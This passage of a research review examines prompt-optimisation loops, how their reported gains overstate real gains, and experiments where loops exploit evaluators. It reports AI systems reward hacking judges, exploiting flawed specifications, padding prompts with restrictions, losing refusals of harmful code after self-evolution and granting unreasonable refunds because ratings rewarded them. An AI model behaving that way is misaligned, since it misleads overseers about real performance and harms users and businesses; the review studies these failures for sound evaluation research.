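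With 16 items, the reported gain exceeded the real gain for every method on every task. On TREC, starting from a good prompt made the overstatement larger relative to the real gain. GEPA's real gain fell from 19.2 points to 1.6, while its reported gain fell only from 38.8 to 25.0. On Banking77, GEPA's reported gain was far larger than its real gain with either starting prompt.

A larger selection set didn't help GEPA find better prompts. The budget in the one-sentence rows was 1,000 scored runs, which larger selection sets use up faster. GEPA could request about 40 rewrites with 16 items but only three to five with 256, and the real gains were about the same. When Hu and Tang extended the budget to 2,250 runs, the 16-item searches on TREC collected 91 prompts and had a real gain of 18.5 points, while the 256-item searches collected nine and had a real gain of 19.0. The 16-item searches now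 overstated their gain by 26.5 points.

MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions before the search, so a larger selection set can improve only the choice among them. On TREC, the larger set raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points and improved it in all five seeds, but each trial required 16 times as many evaluations. On Banking77, where the candidates barely differed, it made the reported gain more accurate but did not produce a useful gain.

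### Choosing from a shortlist

Reported gains can be much less inflated when the final prompt is chosen on a separate pool of items. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on multiple-choice mathematics and law questions. They scored a shortlist of prompts from each search on items the search had not used. With two search methods and four budgets, this gave 176 comparisons between a tuned prompt and the default.

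SIREN repeatedly splits the evaluation items in half, using one half to set a weight for each shortlisted prompt and the other to measure the weighted performance. It averages the results over ten splits and reports a confidence interval. The top prompt's score on the full pool of items was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a reference value. That score matched the reference on whether tuning had helped in 109 of the 176 cases, while SIREN matched it in 167.

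These comparisons exaggerate the effect of luck because the reference uses SIREN's own weights. Each weight is proportional to *e*<sup>*score*</sup>, with scores between 0 and 1, so if two prompts have accuracies of 40 and 30 per cent, the first gets 52.5 per cent of the weight and the second gets 47.5. This keeps the reference close to the shortlist's average, so a prompt that really is the best would beat it without any luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of rule.

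Another of their baselines is more relevant to a developer who will use only the best prompt. It selects the best prompt on half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over ten splits. Using the same items to choose and score the prompt gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average, but a difference that small can still change whether a tuned prompt looks better than the default. With GLM-4, the default prompt scored 25.5 per cent on mathematics. One tuned prompt scored 25.7 per cent when the same items were used to choose and score it, but the split-half estimate was 24.8 per cent.

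### Gains that transferred and gains that reversed

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers ran on their own machines. They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task. SkillOpt makes a limited number of changes at a time and keeps them only if the selection score beats the previous best.

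GEPA produced clear gains on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. On 250 held-out problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent and DeepSeek's from 85.2 to 90.8. Qwen gave more correct answers, whereas most of DeepSeek's gain came from formatting answers so that the marking program could read them. Better formatting is useful if another program has to read the answers, but it isn't evidence of better mathematics.

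On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, neither optimiser improved on a one-line prompt. For Qwen, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. SkillOpt raised Qwen's selection score from 62.0 to 77.6, but Qwen's score on 500 held-out questions fell by 3.2 points. For DeepSeek, SkillOpt accepted one edit that raised the selection score by 0.8 points, but the held-out score fell by 6.2 points.

Two of the DeepSeek results on MATH-500 show that a reported gain means little without details of the search that produced it. GEPA and SkillOpt both reported gains of 6.0 points, but GEPA had compared three candidates on 100 items, while SkillOpt had made 20 comparisons on 50 items. Giummarra and colleagues simulated how much the best candidate would appear to gain if none were really better. For GEPA's search, the simulated gain was below 4.9 points in 95 per cent of cases, so its 6.0 was unlikely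 to be luck alone. For SkillOpt's search, the median simulated gain was 6.2 points, so its reported gain was about what chance would produce. On held-out problems, GEPA's prompt gained 4.4 points on the study's composite score, while SkillOpt's document improved accuracy by 0.4 points.

The simulation treats the candidates as independent, and Giummarra and colleagues present it as a rough guide. They had no simulation for the Qwen run in which a gain of 15.6 points reversed, so they could not judge how likely that result was to arise by chance. Their significance tests account only for chance in which test items were selected. A second run of the same optimiser might return a different prompt with a different real gain.

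### A research agent tested on new topics

Hu and Tang's experiments use short tasks with fixed scoring rules and include no agents or coding tasks. The largest proposer they test has 27 billion parameters. An agent's results usually vary from one attempt to the next, and the selection model predicts a larger overstatement of the gain when the amount of variation differs between candidates.

Other research on self-improving systems, not all of it about prompts, gives some reason for caution. Hu and Tang cite *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle lists variance, task order and underspecification, as one of the works documenting fragile or unreplicated gains. *Phantom Gains* (2026) audits methods that retrain a model on its own output, and Hu and Tang cite it as evidence that such gains can be artefacts of the evaluation. The paper's own measurement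 of how often a model refuses requests outside the training domain gave a different result when repeated.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a prompt loop on an agent. The agent has one module that plans a report and another that searches a fixed collection of articles. GPT-5.4 runs both modules, and GPT-5.5 rewrites their prompts using GEPA. Judges score each report from 0 to 1 based on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims. A report that answers the question incorrectly scores zero.

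Lumer and colleagues ran the search with three seeds, using 24 training tasks and 24 selection tasks. The final test used 500 tasks on 254 other topics.

| Seed | Gain on selection tasks | Gain on 500 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three held-out gains were statistically significant, so the improvement is real by this measure, but the first run overstated it by a factor of 2.6. In that run, the new prompt did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Some of the largest losses occurred because the new prompt put the answer first, which sometimes committed the agent to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

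Lumer and colleagues attribute the overstatement mainly to choosing among seven candidates on only 24 tasks with judges whose scores vary. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key to the training questions, but the key could hardly have raised scores on the selection tasks, which covered different topics. It didn't help much on the training questions either, where the gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics.

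The form of the feedback affected whether gains carried over to held-out tasks. When the proposer received a separate comment on each aspect of citation quality, the average score on 120 held-out tasks rose by 0.075. When it received only a single overall score, the average held-out score fell by 0.021, even though the selection score rose by 0.040. Each average covers only two runs, but the result fits GEPA's earlier advantage on tasks where the feedback identified the missing documents.

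Testing on new topics doesn't check the judges, because the same judges scored both the search and the final test. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company. The gain was 0.129 under this judge and 0.069 under the original ones. One of the researchers also labelled a small sample of citations without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with the original judge on factual support in 80 per cent of cases. Both checks were small, but neither gave any sign that the gain came from exploiting one family of judges.

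### Stricter acceptance rules

If greedy loops keep lucky changes, one remedy is to require more evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a betting rule for this. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same items, and the rule ignores any item that both get right or both get wrong. Each time the results differ, an imaginary gambler who started with 1 unit bets half of the current total on the candidate, so the total grows by half if the candidate wins and halves if it loses. The loop accepts the candidate if the total reaches 20.

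If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is fair at best. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20, so the chance of accepting such a candidate is at most 5 per cent. This limit holds even if the loop checks the total after every item and stops as soon as it can decide. The rule requires a lot of evidence. Eight wins are enough if there are no losses, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten. In the shop's example, three repaired messages and one broken one would leave the gambler with only 1.69 of the 20 units needed.

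ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, using 40 selection items and 120 separate items to check each decision. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement possible. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, greedy loops accepted an average of 3.4 changes, and 42 per cent of those brought no improvement on the separate items. PACE accepted only the removal, and both methods gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-weight model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation, while greedy acceptance gained 54 on average and varied widely between seeds. A simpler test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE in both cases.

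In other runs, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy loops still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of these brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Both situations favour a strict rule, because the available gain is either very large or absent. Hu and Tang tested stricter rules where useful changes were smaller and more varied. *McNemar's test* also counts only items whose results differ, and requires a split that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. *Select-then-confirm* picks the best rewrite on half of the selection items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The *pilot-calibrated* rule applies the threshold from the selection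 model, using earlier runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are. The table shows held-out gains with 16 selection items.

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar's test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Pilot-calibrated | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the alternative acceptance rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. Across the four settings, the pilot-calibrated rule ended 2.1 points behind it (*p* = 0.06) and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind (*p* = 0.19). McNemar's test was the safest choice on Banking77, where there was little to gain, but it lost the most real gain on TREC. In eight TREC runs with the smaller model, it accepted only two changes. This reduced the final inflation in the logged scores from 17.3 to 5.9 points, but it also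 lost more than half of the real gain.

The stricter rules had looked better in a test of single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, while pilot-calibrated decisions raised it by 0.28 and PACE decisions by 0.02. Whole runs reuse the selection set, so lock-in may make greedy acceptance more cautious, though Hu and Tang's evidence for this explanation is indirect.

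The two studies agree that greedy loops accept many useless changes, but differ on how much harm this does. The harm seems to depend on what else the loop could find. A strict acceptance rule is sensible when the prompt is already good or when an unnecessary change is itself harmful, but it is a poor choice early in a search from a weak prompt, when rejecting a real improvement may do more harm than keeping a few useless changes. PACE's 5 per cent limit applies to one candidate at a time, tested on items that weren't used to choose it, so it doesn't cover a loop that picks the best of four rewrites and then tests the winner on the same items.

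### A small audit set

Measuring the gain accurately is easier than preventing bad decisions. Hu and Tang set aside *audit* items that the loop never uses, and used them to score only the starting prompt and the incumbent after 19 rounds. With 64 audit items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates.

Over 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own reports were too high by 10.8 points on average. Their root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias, bringing the average error to zero, and had a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points. Quadrupling the selection set to 64 items would have cost far more than the audit and left a root-mean-square error of 9.0 points in the loop's own report.

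The average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so a 64-item audit often can't show whether a given run helped. Doubling the audit set reduced the typical error to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The audit results also can't be used to guide the search, because a developer who reruns the loop until the audit looks good is using the audit as another selection set.

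Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no extra labels. It multiplies the measured advantage of each accepted rewrite by the loop's own estimate of *h*², the share that is real. This removed most of the bias on average, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The correction can't remove the luck that an incumbent builds up over many rounds on the same items, because that luck affects the measured gains of all the candidates together.

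### What the gains cost

A loop that produces a real gain may still be a poor use of resources if a simpler method would have achieved the same gain. Hu and Tang wrote a 141-word instruction defining the 50 TREC categories. It raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 37.2 to 54.5 per cent, a gain of 17 percentage points, while a loop that used about 20,000 evaluations gained 20. The same instruction raised the smaller model's accuracy by less than a point, while the loop raised it by 24. The loop's best prompts for the smaller model included worked examples and rules about answer format. For the larger model, writing the short instruction would have been the better choice, but it would have been hard to know this beforehand.

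Lumer and colleagues made a similar comparison by deleting the answer key from their winning prompt. With only the remaining rules, such as one claim per citation, the prompt gained 0.047 on 100 held-out tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. They conclude that a person who wrote down these rules would get most of the benefit. The evidence for this is weak. The smaller gain is not statistically significant, and the rules came from the optimiser, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have thought of them on their own.

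Token use matters too. The optimised research agent used about 193,000 tokens per query instead of 146,000, a rise of 32 per cent, because it retrieved more text. The search for the new prompt used about 40 million tokens, and the extra tokens used in running it would exceed that total after about 850 queries. GEPA's prompt for Qwen on MATH-500 also used more tokens, although the answers arrived sooner.

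Agents' results can also be improved with *test-time scaling*, which uses extra computation on each task, for example through best-of-*n* selection. According to Hu and Tang, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that evolved harnesses, the programs that control an agent, do not consistently beat test-time scaling when both have the same budget. Beating a single attempt by the original agent is therefore not enough to justify searching for a better harness.

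The comparison also depends on how often people will use the resulting prompt. A search that takes 2,250 scored runs uses as many runs as nine extra attempts on each of 250 tasks. For a benchmark of that size, repeated sampling is a fair alternative. For a service that handles thousands of similar tasks a day, the search soon becomes worthwhile, provided that the prompt's gain is real and it doesn't make each task much more expensive.

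## Experiments in which loops exploit their evaluator

Held-out items can show how much of a gain was luck, but they can't reveal a mistake the evaluator makes every time. To find such mistakes, researchers compare the evaluator's scores with a measure the loop never used, such as human ratings, a second judge's scores or a test of a different quality. Results have been mixed. In one experiment, a judge's scores rose well above those of human raters. In another, every prompt tuned for one judge also raised a second judge's scores.

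### Essays that improved only for their judge

*In-context reward hacking* is reward hacking that happens through the text a model reads, without any change to its weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* by having a model edit college application essays. The experiment had the same cycle of writing, scoring and rewriting as a prompt loop, although the model revised essays within a conversation instead of revising a prompt.

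The researchers began with 23 personal essays that people had written without a language model. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score and suggested improvements. The "author", the same model with different instructions, then rewrote the essay. After five rounds there were six versions of each essay, including the original.

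Human raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same criteria. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence, so a rater couldn't give credit for progress. Pan and colleagues also used an *offline* judge, the same model with the same criteria, but shown one essay at a time and none of the conversation.

When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human raters' scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising. The offline judge stayed close to the human raters.

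The offline judge's scores suggest that the inflation depended on seeing the conversation. A judge that has just asked for more vivid details, for example, might give credit for the attempt to add them. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the edits move towards essays that both misjudge. But the offline judge was also the same model and should have shared those blind spots.

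Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw one round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because the pair that saw the least showed reward hacking and the mismatched pairs, which saw more, did not. But with only 23 essays in each arrangement, the mismatched pairs could have had a gap too small to reach significance. It's also unclear why matching histories should matter so much.

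The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its judge overrated the middle versions, but the human scores rose in the later rounds and came closer to the judge's. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less susceptible. It could also mean that GPT-4 was a better editor, and that its essays improved enough to merit scores that had been too high.

The offline judge is the more relevant comparison for prompt loops, because a loop can easily have its judge score each answer without showing it earlier versions or its own past advice. The essay experiment suggests that this removes one source of score inflation, but it would not help with a judge that overrates certain phrases wherever they appear.

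### Side effects and changes of policy

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a paper from the same year by a different Pan and colleagues, uses the term more broadly, to include harmful side effects of pursuing a goal. In one of its experiments, a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic.

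The essay experiment compared two measurements of the same quality, using the same written criteria, while the tweet experiment measured a second quality that the model hadn't been asked to protect. The tweets would have been a success if only engagement mattered. Most organisations also care about how they get attention, so for them engagement is an incomplete measure of a good tweet.

*Feedback Loops* also separates refining outputs from refining policies. A system refines an output when it reworks a particular piece of text, like the tweets, or like a reply that the shop's model might rewrite until the customer was satisfied. It refines its policy when feedback changes how it approaches its tasks, which is what happens in a prompt loop. The shop's model would be refining its policy if it began to offer refunds more often after feedback showed that they satisfy customers.

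### What newer models have shown

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 have related weaknesses. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) gave models creative-writing and coding tasks with flawed specifications, and the models exploited the flaws in 50 to 70 per cent of cases. The researchers then had each model criticise its own response and rewrite the specification, which typically reduced the flaw by more than 90 per cent. The flaws were deliberate, so the exploitation rate doesn't show how often ordinary specifications lead models astray. The rewrites suggest that a model can often repair a bad rule it has just exploited if something prompts it to look, which a loop that asks only for a higher score doesn't do.

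Judges are especially vulnerable when they have no correct answer to compare with. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that such judges measure how plausible an answer looks, and reported a false-positive rate of 71.9 per cent. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent when the judge had to commit to its own answer first. The paper studied *self-play*, in which a model trains on its own output and its weights change, so it doesn't show how often a prompt loop would exploit the same weakness. The remedy also requires a judge that can answer the question, which is harder to arrange for an essay than for an arithmetic problem.

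### Prompts that are stricter than the task

Exploits can also appear in a prompt's wording. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked for such exploits while testing a new optimiser of the same name, which compares prompts instead of scoring them. The optimiser starts with a small pool of prompts and repeats four steps.

1. Draw two prompts at random and run the generator with each.
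2. Give a judge both sets of outputs and a plain-language description of what they should achieve. The judge picks the better set and explains what is wrong with the other. It doesn't see the prompts, so a prompt can't win by describing itself well.
3. Give the losing prompt and the explanation to the proposer, which writes an improved version.
4. Add the new version to the pool.

There is no acceptance rule during the search, because every new prompt joins the pool. PrefPO chooses which one to return at the end.

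The main test used 148 tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned letter. GPT-4o was the generator, and GPT-5 was both judge and proposer. PrefPO reworded each task separately for 15 rounds. It returned a version that obeyed every rule in all 20 runs, or the most reliable version if none did. Singhal and colleagues also ran TextGrad for 15 rounds and chose its final prompts the same way.

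One task is to write a newspaper advertisement for a dog cage in fewer than 200 words, using the word "unfortunately" three to five times. An optimised version limits the advertisement to 150 words and requires exactly three uses of "unfortunately", never at the start of a sentence and always before a comma or full stop. Singhal and colleagues call this *prompt hacking*, which they define as adding restrictions beyond the criteria to make a pass more likely. In another case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65".

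A separate judge, GPT-4.1, checked the results for prompt hacking. PrefPO-Minimal is a variant that tells the proposer to make as few changes as possible.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Obeyed all rules in 20 runs out of 20 | Average length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 12.8% | – | 1.0 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
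| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |

TextGrad's prompts were flagged more than twice as often as PrefPO's, but its pass rate was only about 2 points higher, well within the margin of error. Most of the extra restrictions apparently did little to help.

The flag rates need caution because Singhal and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, and no person checked the flags. The judge usually gave the same verdict all three times, but this consistency does not show that its verdicts were correct. It flagged 19 of the 148 original, unoptimised tasks, including one that merely asked for a reply in English. A single unnecessary restriction was also enough for a flag, so TextGrad's much longer prompts had more chances to be flagged.

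Sixteen employees of Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, checked some of the judge's other ratings by rating a small sample of prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. Their ratings correlated only modestly with the judge's (*r* = 0.36), and the employees agreed little with one another. They preferred PrefPO's prompts on average, but this doesn't show whether the judge could recognise hacking. The difference between 37 and 86 per cent is large enough that its direction is probably right, but the exact figures could easily be wrong.

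Whether a stricter prompt is reward hacking is also debatable. A person with a limit of 200 words might sensibly aim for 150. The resulting advertisement follows every stated rule, and new runs would confirm that the model now follows the rules more reliably. But the stricter limit could harm a quality that no rule covers, since some advertisements would read better at 180 words. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make responses worse, but they measured rule-following and the prompts themselves, not the quality of the responses. The experiment is good evidence that optimisers narrow a task to suit its checker, but much weaker evidence that users get worse results.

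Another of their experiments shows that a fallible judge can still lead to real gains. They ran PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks with known answers, ten times per task with the answers shown to its judge and ten times without. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 71.3 per cent with a basic prompt, 83.9 when the judge had no answers and 87.5 when it had them. Part of the rise may have come from the phrase "Think step by step", which was already in one of the two starting prompts. When the judge had no answers, the final prompt still seems to have been chosen using labelled items.

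Hiding the answers made little difference on six of the nine tasks. It lowered the score by 14 points on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to, where GPT-5 got only 72 per cent right by itself. Singhal and colleagues think the judge couldn't reliably pick the better of two sets of answers on that task.

### Damage to qualities that nobody scored

A loop can also damage something its evaluator doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they store lessons from earlier work. The artifact in these experiments is the memory that the agent reads before each new task.

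The first agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on a software-repair benchmark and turned its attempts into written strategies. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor produced the code requested.

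Refusals had no effect on the repair benchmark's score, so nothing in the loop preserved them. The repair tasks didn't reward harmful code either, so the agent wasn't exploiting a flaw in how the benchmark scored repairs. The experiment compared an agent with strategies in its memory to one with no memory, so it doesn't show what in the memory caused the change. The strategies themselves may have weakened the agent's caution, or any long passage of coding advice might have had a similar effect.

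In a related experiment, a search system called AFlow spent 20 rounds revising the program that coordinates an agent's model calls, to improve results on ordinary coding problems. Afterwards, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the success rate of those requests had risen from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The winning program generated three solutions and had a model combine them or choose the best. On harmful requests, this last step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which was sometimes the most dangerous. A reviewer could easily have approved the program, because choosing among several attempts is a normal way to get better code.

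The next experiments are closer to reward hacking. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and their feedback, followed by a new request. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 60 per cent of cases, these three followed whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the records, none of the models gave an unsafe response.

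Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, these rates measure how readily a model follows a misleading pattern, not how often one would arise in practice. In a simulation of how such a pattern could arise, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service and stored its experiences. The researchers tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings.

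The shop might see this kind of policy change if it let customer ratings rewrite its model's instructions. The rating probably reflected how the customer felt, but it was a bad measure of whether the business should have paid. The abruptness matters for oversight because a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. However, the experiment used only ten test requests at a time and a single simulated history, so it can't show whether sudden changes are typical.

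Shao and colleagues also tried warning the agent that memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently. In the hand-written cases, the warning reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. For the coding agent, it raised the refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4.

An outsider could cause similar damage deliberately. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that tampered feedback can steer an optimiser towards unsafe prompts.

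### Legal answers that pleased two judges

If loops mainly exploit the quirks of their own judge, their gains should shrink under a different judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, using open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. They used ProTeGi to improve the prompts of four models, once with scores and criticism from Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, and once with those from DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. Each search ran for six rounds, using 60 questions to generate criticism and 240 to select prompts. Both judges then marked the models' answers to 2,541 other questions.

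The table shows how many points each prompt gained over the benchmark's original prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model answering | Tuned for DeepSeek, marked by DeepSeek | Tuned for Qwen, marked by DeepSeek | Tuned for Qwen, marked by Qwen | Tuned for DeepSeek, marked by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
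| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

Every prompt improved scores under the judge not used to tune it. For three of the four models, DeepSeek gave higher scores to the prompts tuned for Qwen than to those tuned for DeepSeek itself. This is hard to explain if the loops had mostly fitted the prompts to one judge's peculiarities.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of criticism each judge gave. DeepSeek's feedback tended to be about things an answer shouldn't have included, so its prompts accumulated prohibitions and narrow rules, such as how to treat the taxation of general partnerships. Qwen's feedback was more often about what was missing, which led to general outlines that moved from the legal questions to the relevant law, the analysis and a conclusion. Such an outline is useful for far more questions than a rule about partnerships.

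They conclude that developers should optimise with lenient judges, but the evidence for this is limited. They compared only one lenient judge with one strict one, and the two models differ in many ways besides strictness. Each combination also had only one optimisation run, and the standard errors, about half a point, don't cover differences between runs.

The transfer between judges is more convincing than the explanation for it, but it doesn't show whether the answers improved. Two language models can share a bias, and a preference for longer answers is an obvious candidate. Wahi points out that a prompt optimiser can exploit this preference just by adding an instruction to elaborate, which would raise the marks given by any judge that shares it.

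To look for real improvement, Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains. The original answers were weak, and the new ones were more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the new prompt made a genuine improvement by removing a restriction on the choice of applicable law that had kept the model from reaching the correct answer. But all the improved answers were longer, and the judges didn't deduct marks for length even when they remarked on it. The ten questions were also chosen for their large gains, so they are weak evidence about the other 2,531.

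A further test used the benchmark's own panel of three judges, which gives each answer the lowest of the three marks. With Qwen3-32B as the generator, tuning the prompt for the panel raised the panel's score by only 0.79 points. The tuned prompt gained 0.99 points when Qwen was the only judge and lost 0.78 when DeepSeek was. A panel that counts only the lowest mark should be harder to exploit, so the small gain could mean that the larger gains came partly from exploitation. Elganayni and colleagues offer another explanation, that the judges' criticisms contradicted one another and left the proposer with no clear direction. One set of small changes isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

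The essay experiment compared its judge's scores with human ratings, and the legal experiment would need a similar comparison. Lawyers could mark a random sample of old and new answers without knowing which prompt produced each one. A cheaper check would be to change the original prompt only by asking for longer answers, then measure how much of the gain this produces.

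## Reports from prompt loops in production use

Companies also run prompt loops on their own work, without planting flaws for the loops to find. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is the fullest published account of such loops going wrong. It covers several months of work on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. These loops produced the case described earlier, in which a prompt passed more of a judge's tests by adopting the judge's vocabulary.

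The account has one author and no independent replication. Most of its test suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. The systems are internal, so outsiders can't inspect the logs. A field report can still show that a failure happens and how, because its author can trace a bad change from cause to effect, but it can't show how often the failure happens. Wahi recorded the failures while pursuing other goals and warns readers not to infer frequencies from them. In the theoretical paper, Wahi likewise describes the incidents as evidence of exploitation and regression, "not a controlled estimate" of how the score and true performance diverge over a run.

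### Two loops and ten test suites

Nine of the ten suites test document review, with 9 to 100 cases each. Seven of these cover compliance policies and use human contract reviewers' decisions as labels. They score each answer on its verdict about a clause, the passage it quotes and its explanation. In the two larger contract suites, a judge decides whether the model's output satisfies a written statement. The tenth suite contains 54 directories of code, which a model rates from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness.

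One loop improves the instructions of the agents that review documents. Another improves the instructions of the code-rating judge, so in that loop the judge is the generator. The evaluator is a formula that measures how far the judge's ratings are from reference ratings. Senior engineers supplied the reference ratings for 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match the engineers supplied the other 39, and Wahi acknowledges that the paper argues against this arrangement.

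### Judge, scoring software, labels and optimiser

Wahi describes eleven failures and groups them by where the error enters. Some began with the judge, which overrated code that looked tidy. One service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would crash the service under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another library silently discarded every error, and the judge described this as defensive. Telling the judge to read more carefully would probably not help, because it had read the faulty code and counted it as a strength. These cases show that the judge had a consistent bias, but they don't show that a prompt loop exploited it.

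An early version of the judge loop accepted a broken prompt because of a fault in the scoring software. The proposer had replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned prose instead of ratings in the required format. The software couldn't read the prose and, without reporting an error, recorded a 3 for every quality. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop accepted the prompt.

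A constant score of 3 can have a lower average error than a real judge's scores because it is never more than 2 points off. Suppose engineers rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 3 and 5. The judge is off by 1 point on average and the constant by only half a point, although the constant is the same for good and bad code. Testing on held-out directories might well have shown the same false gain, because the software would have recorded a 3 for them too. This is reward hacking, even though nothing suggests the proposer was aiming for it.

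The software could also reject good work. One rule compared the passage the model quoted with the reviewer's passage and required at least half of the words found in either one to appear in both. A model that quoted only the 15 operative words of the reviewer's 40-word passage would score 15/40, or 0.375, and fail.

A wrong label did more direct damage. The program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels searched each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, it labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had written otherwise. It therefore mislabelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked its answer as a false alarm. The proposer then treated the correct answer as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

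*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor* found that wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy, but its rewrites mostly added general advice. In this case, the prompt already contained specific rules that the proposer could delete. If the loop reran the suite before keeping the change, as the team's later system does, the suite must have contained few correctly labelled cases that depended on those rules.

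The vocabulary case involved no bad label. The judge that compared explanations gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so the proposer had the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. This accounted for the whole rise in the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The rise is hard to assess because Wahi doesn't give the number of explanations. No set of fewer than 65 explanations can produce both percentages, and the suites that score explanations have at most 19 cases each, so the figures must pool several suites or runs, or cover a different number of explanations before and after.

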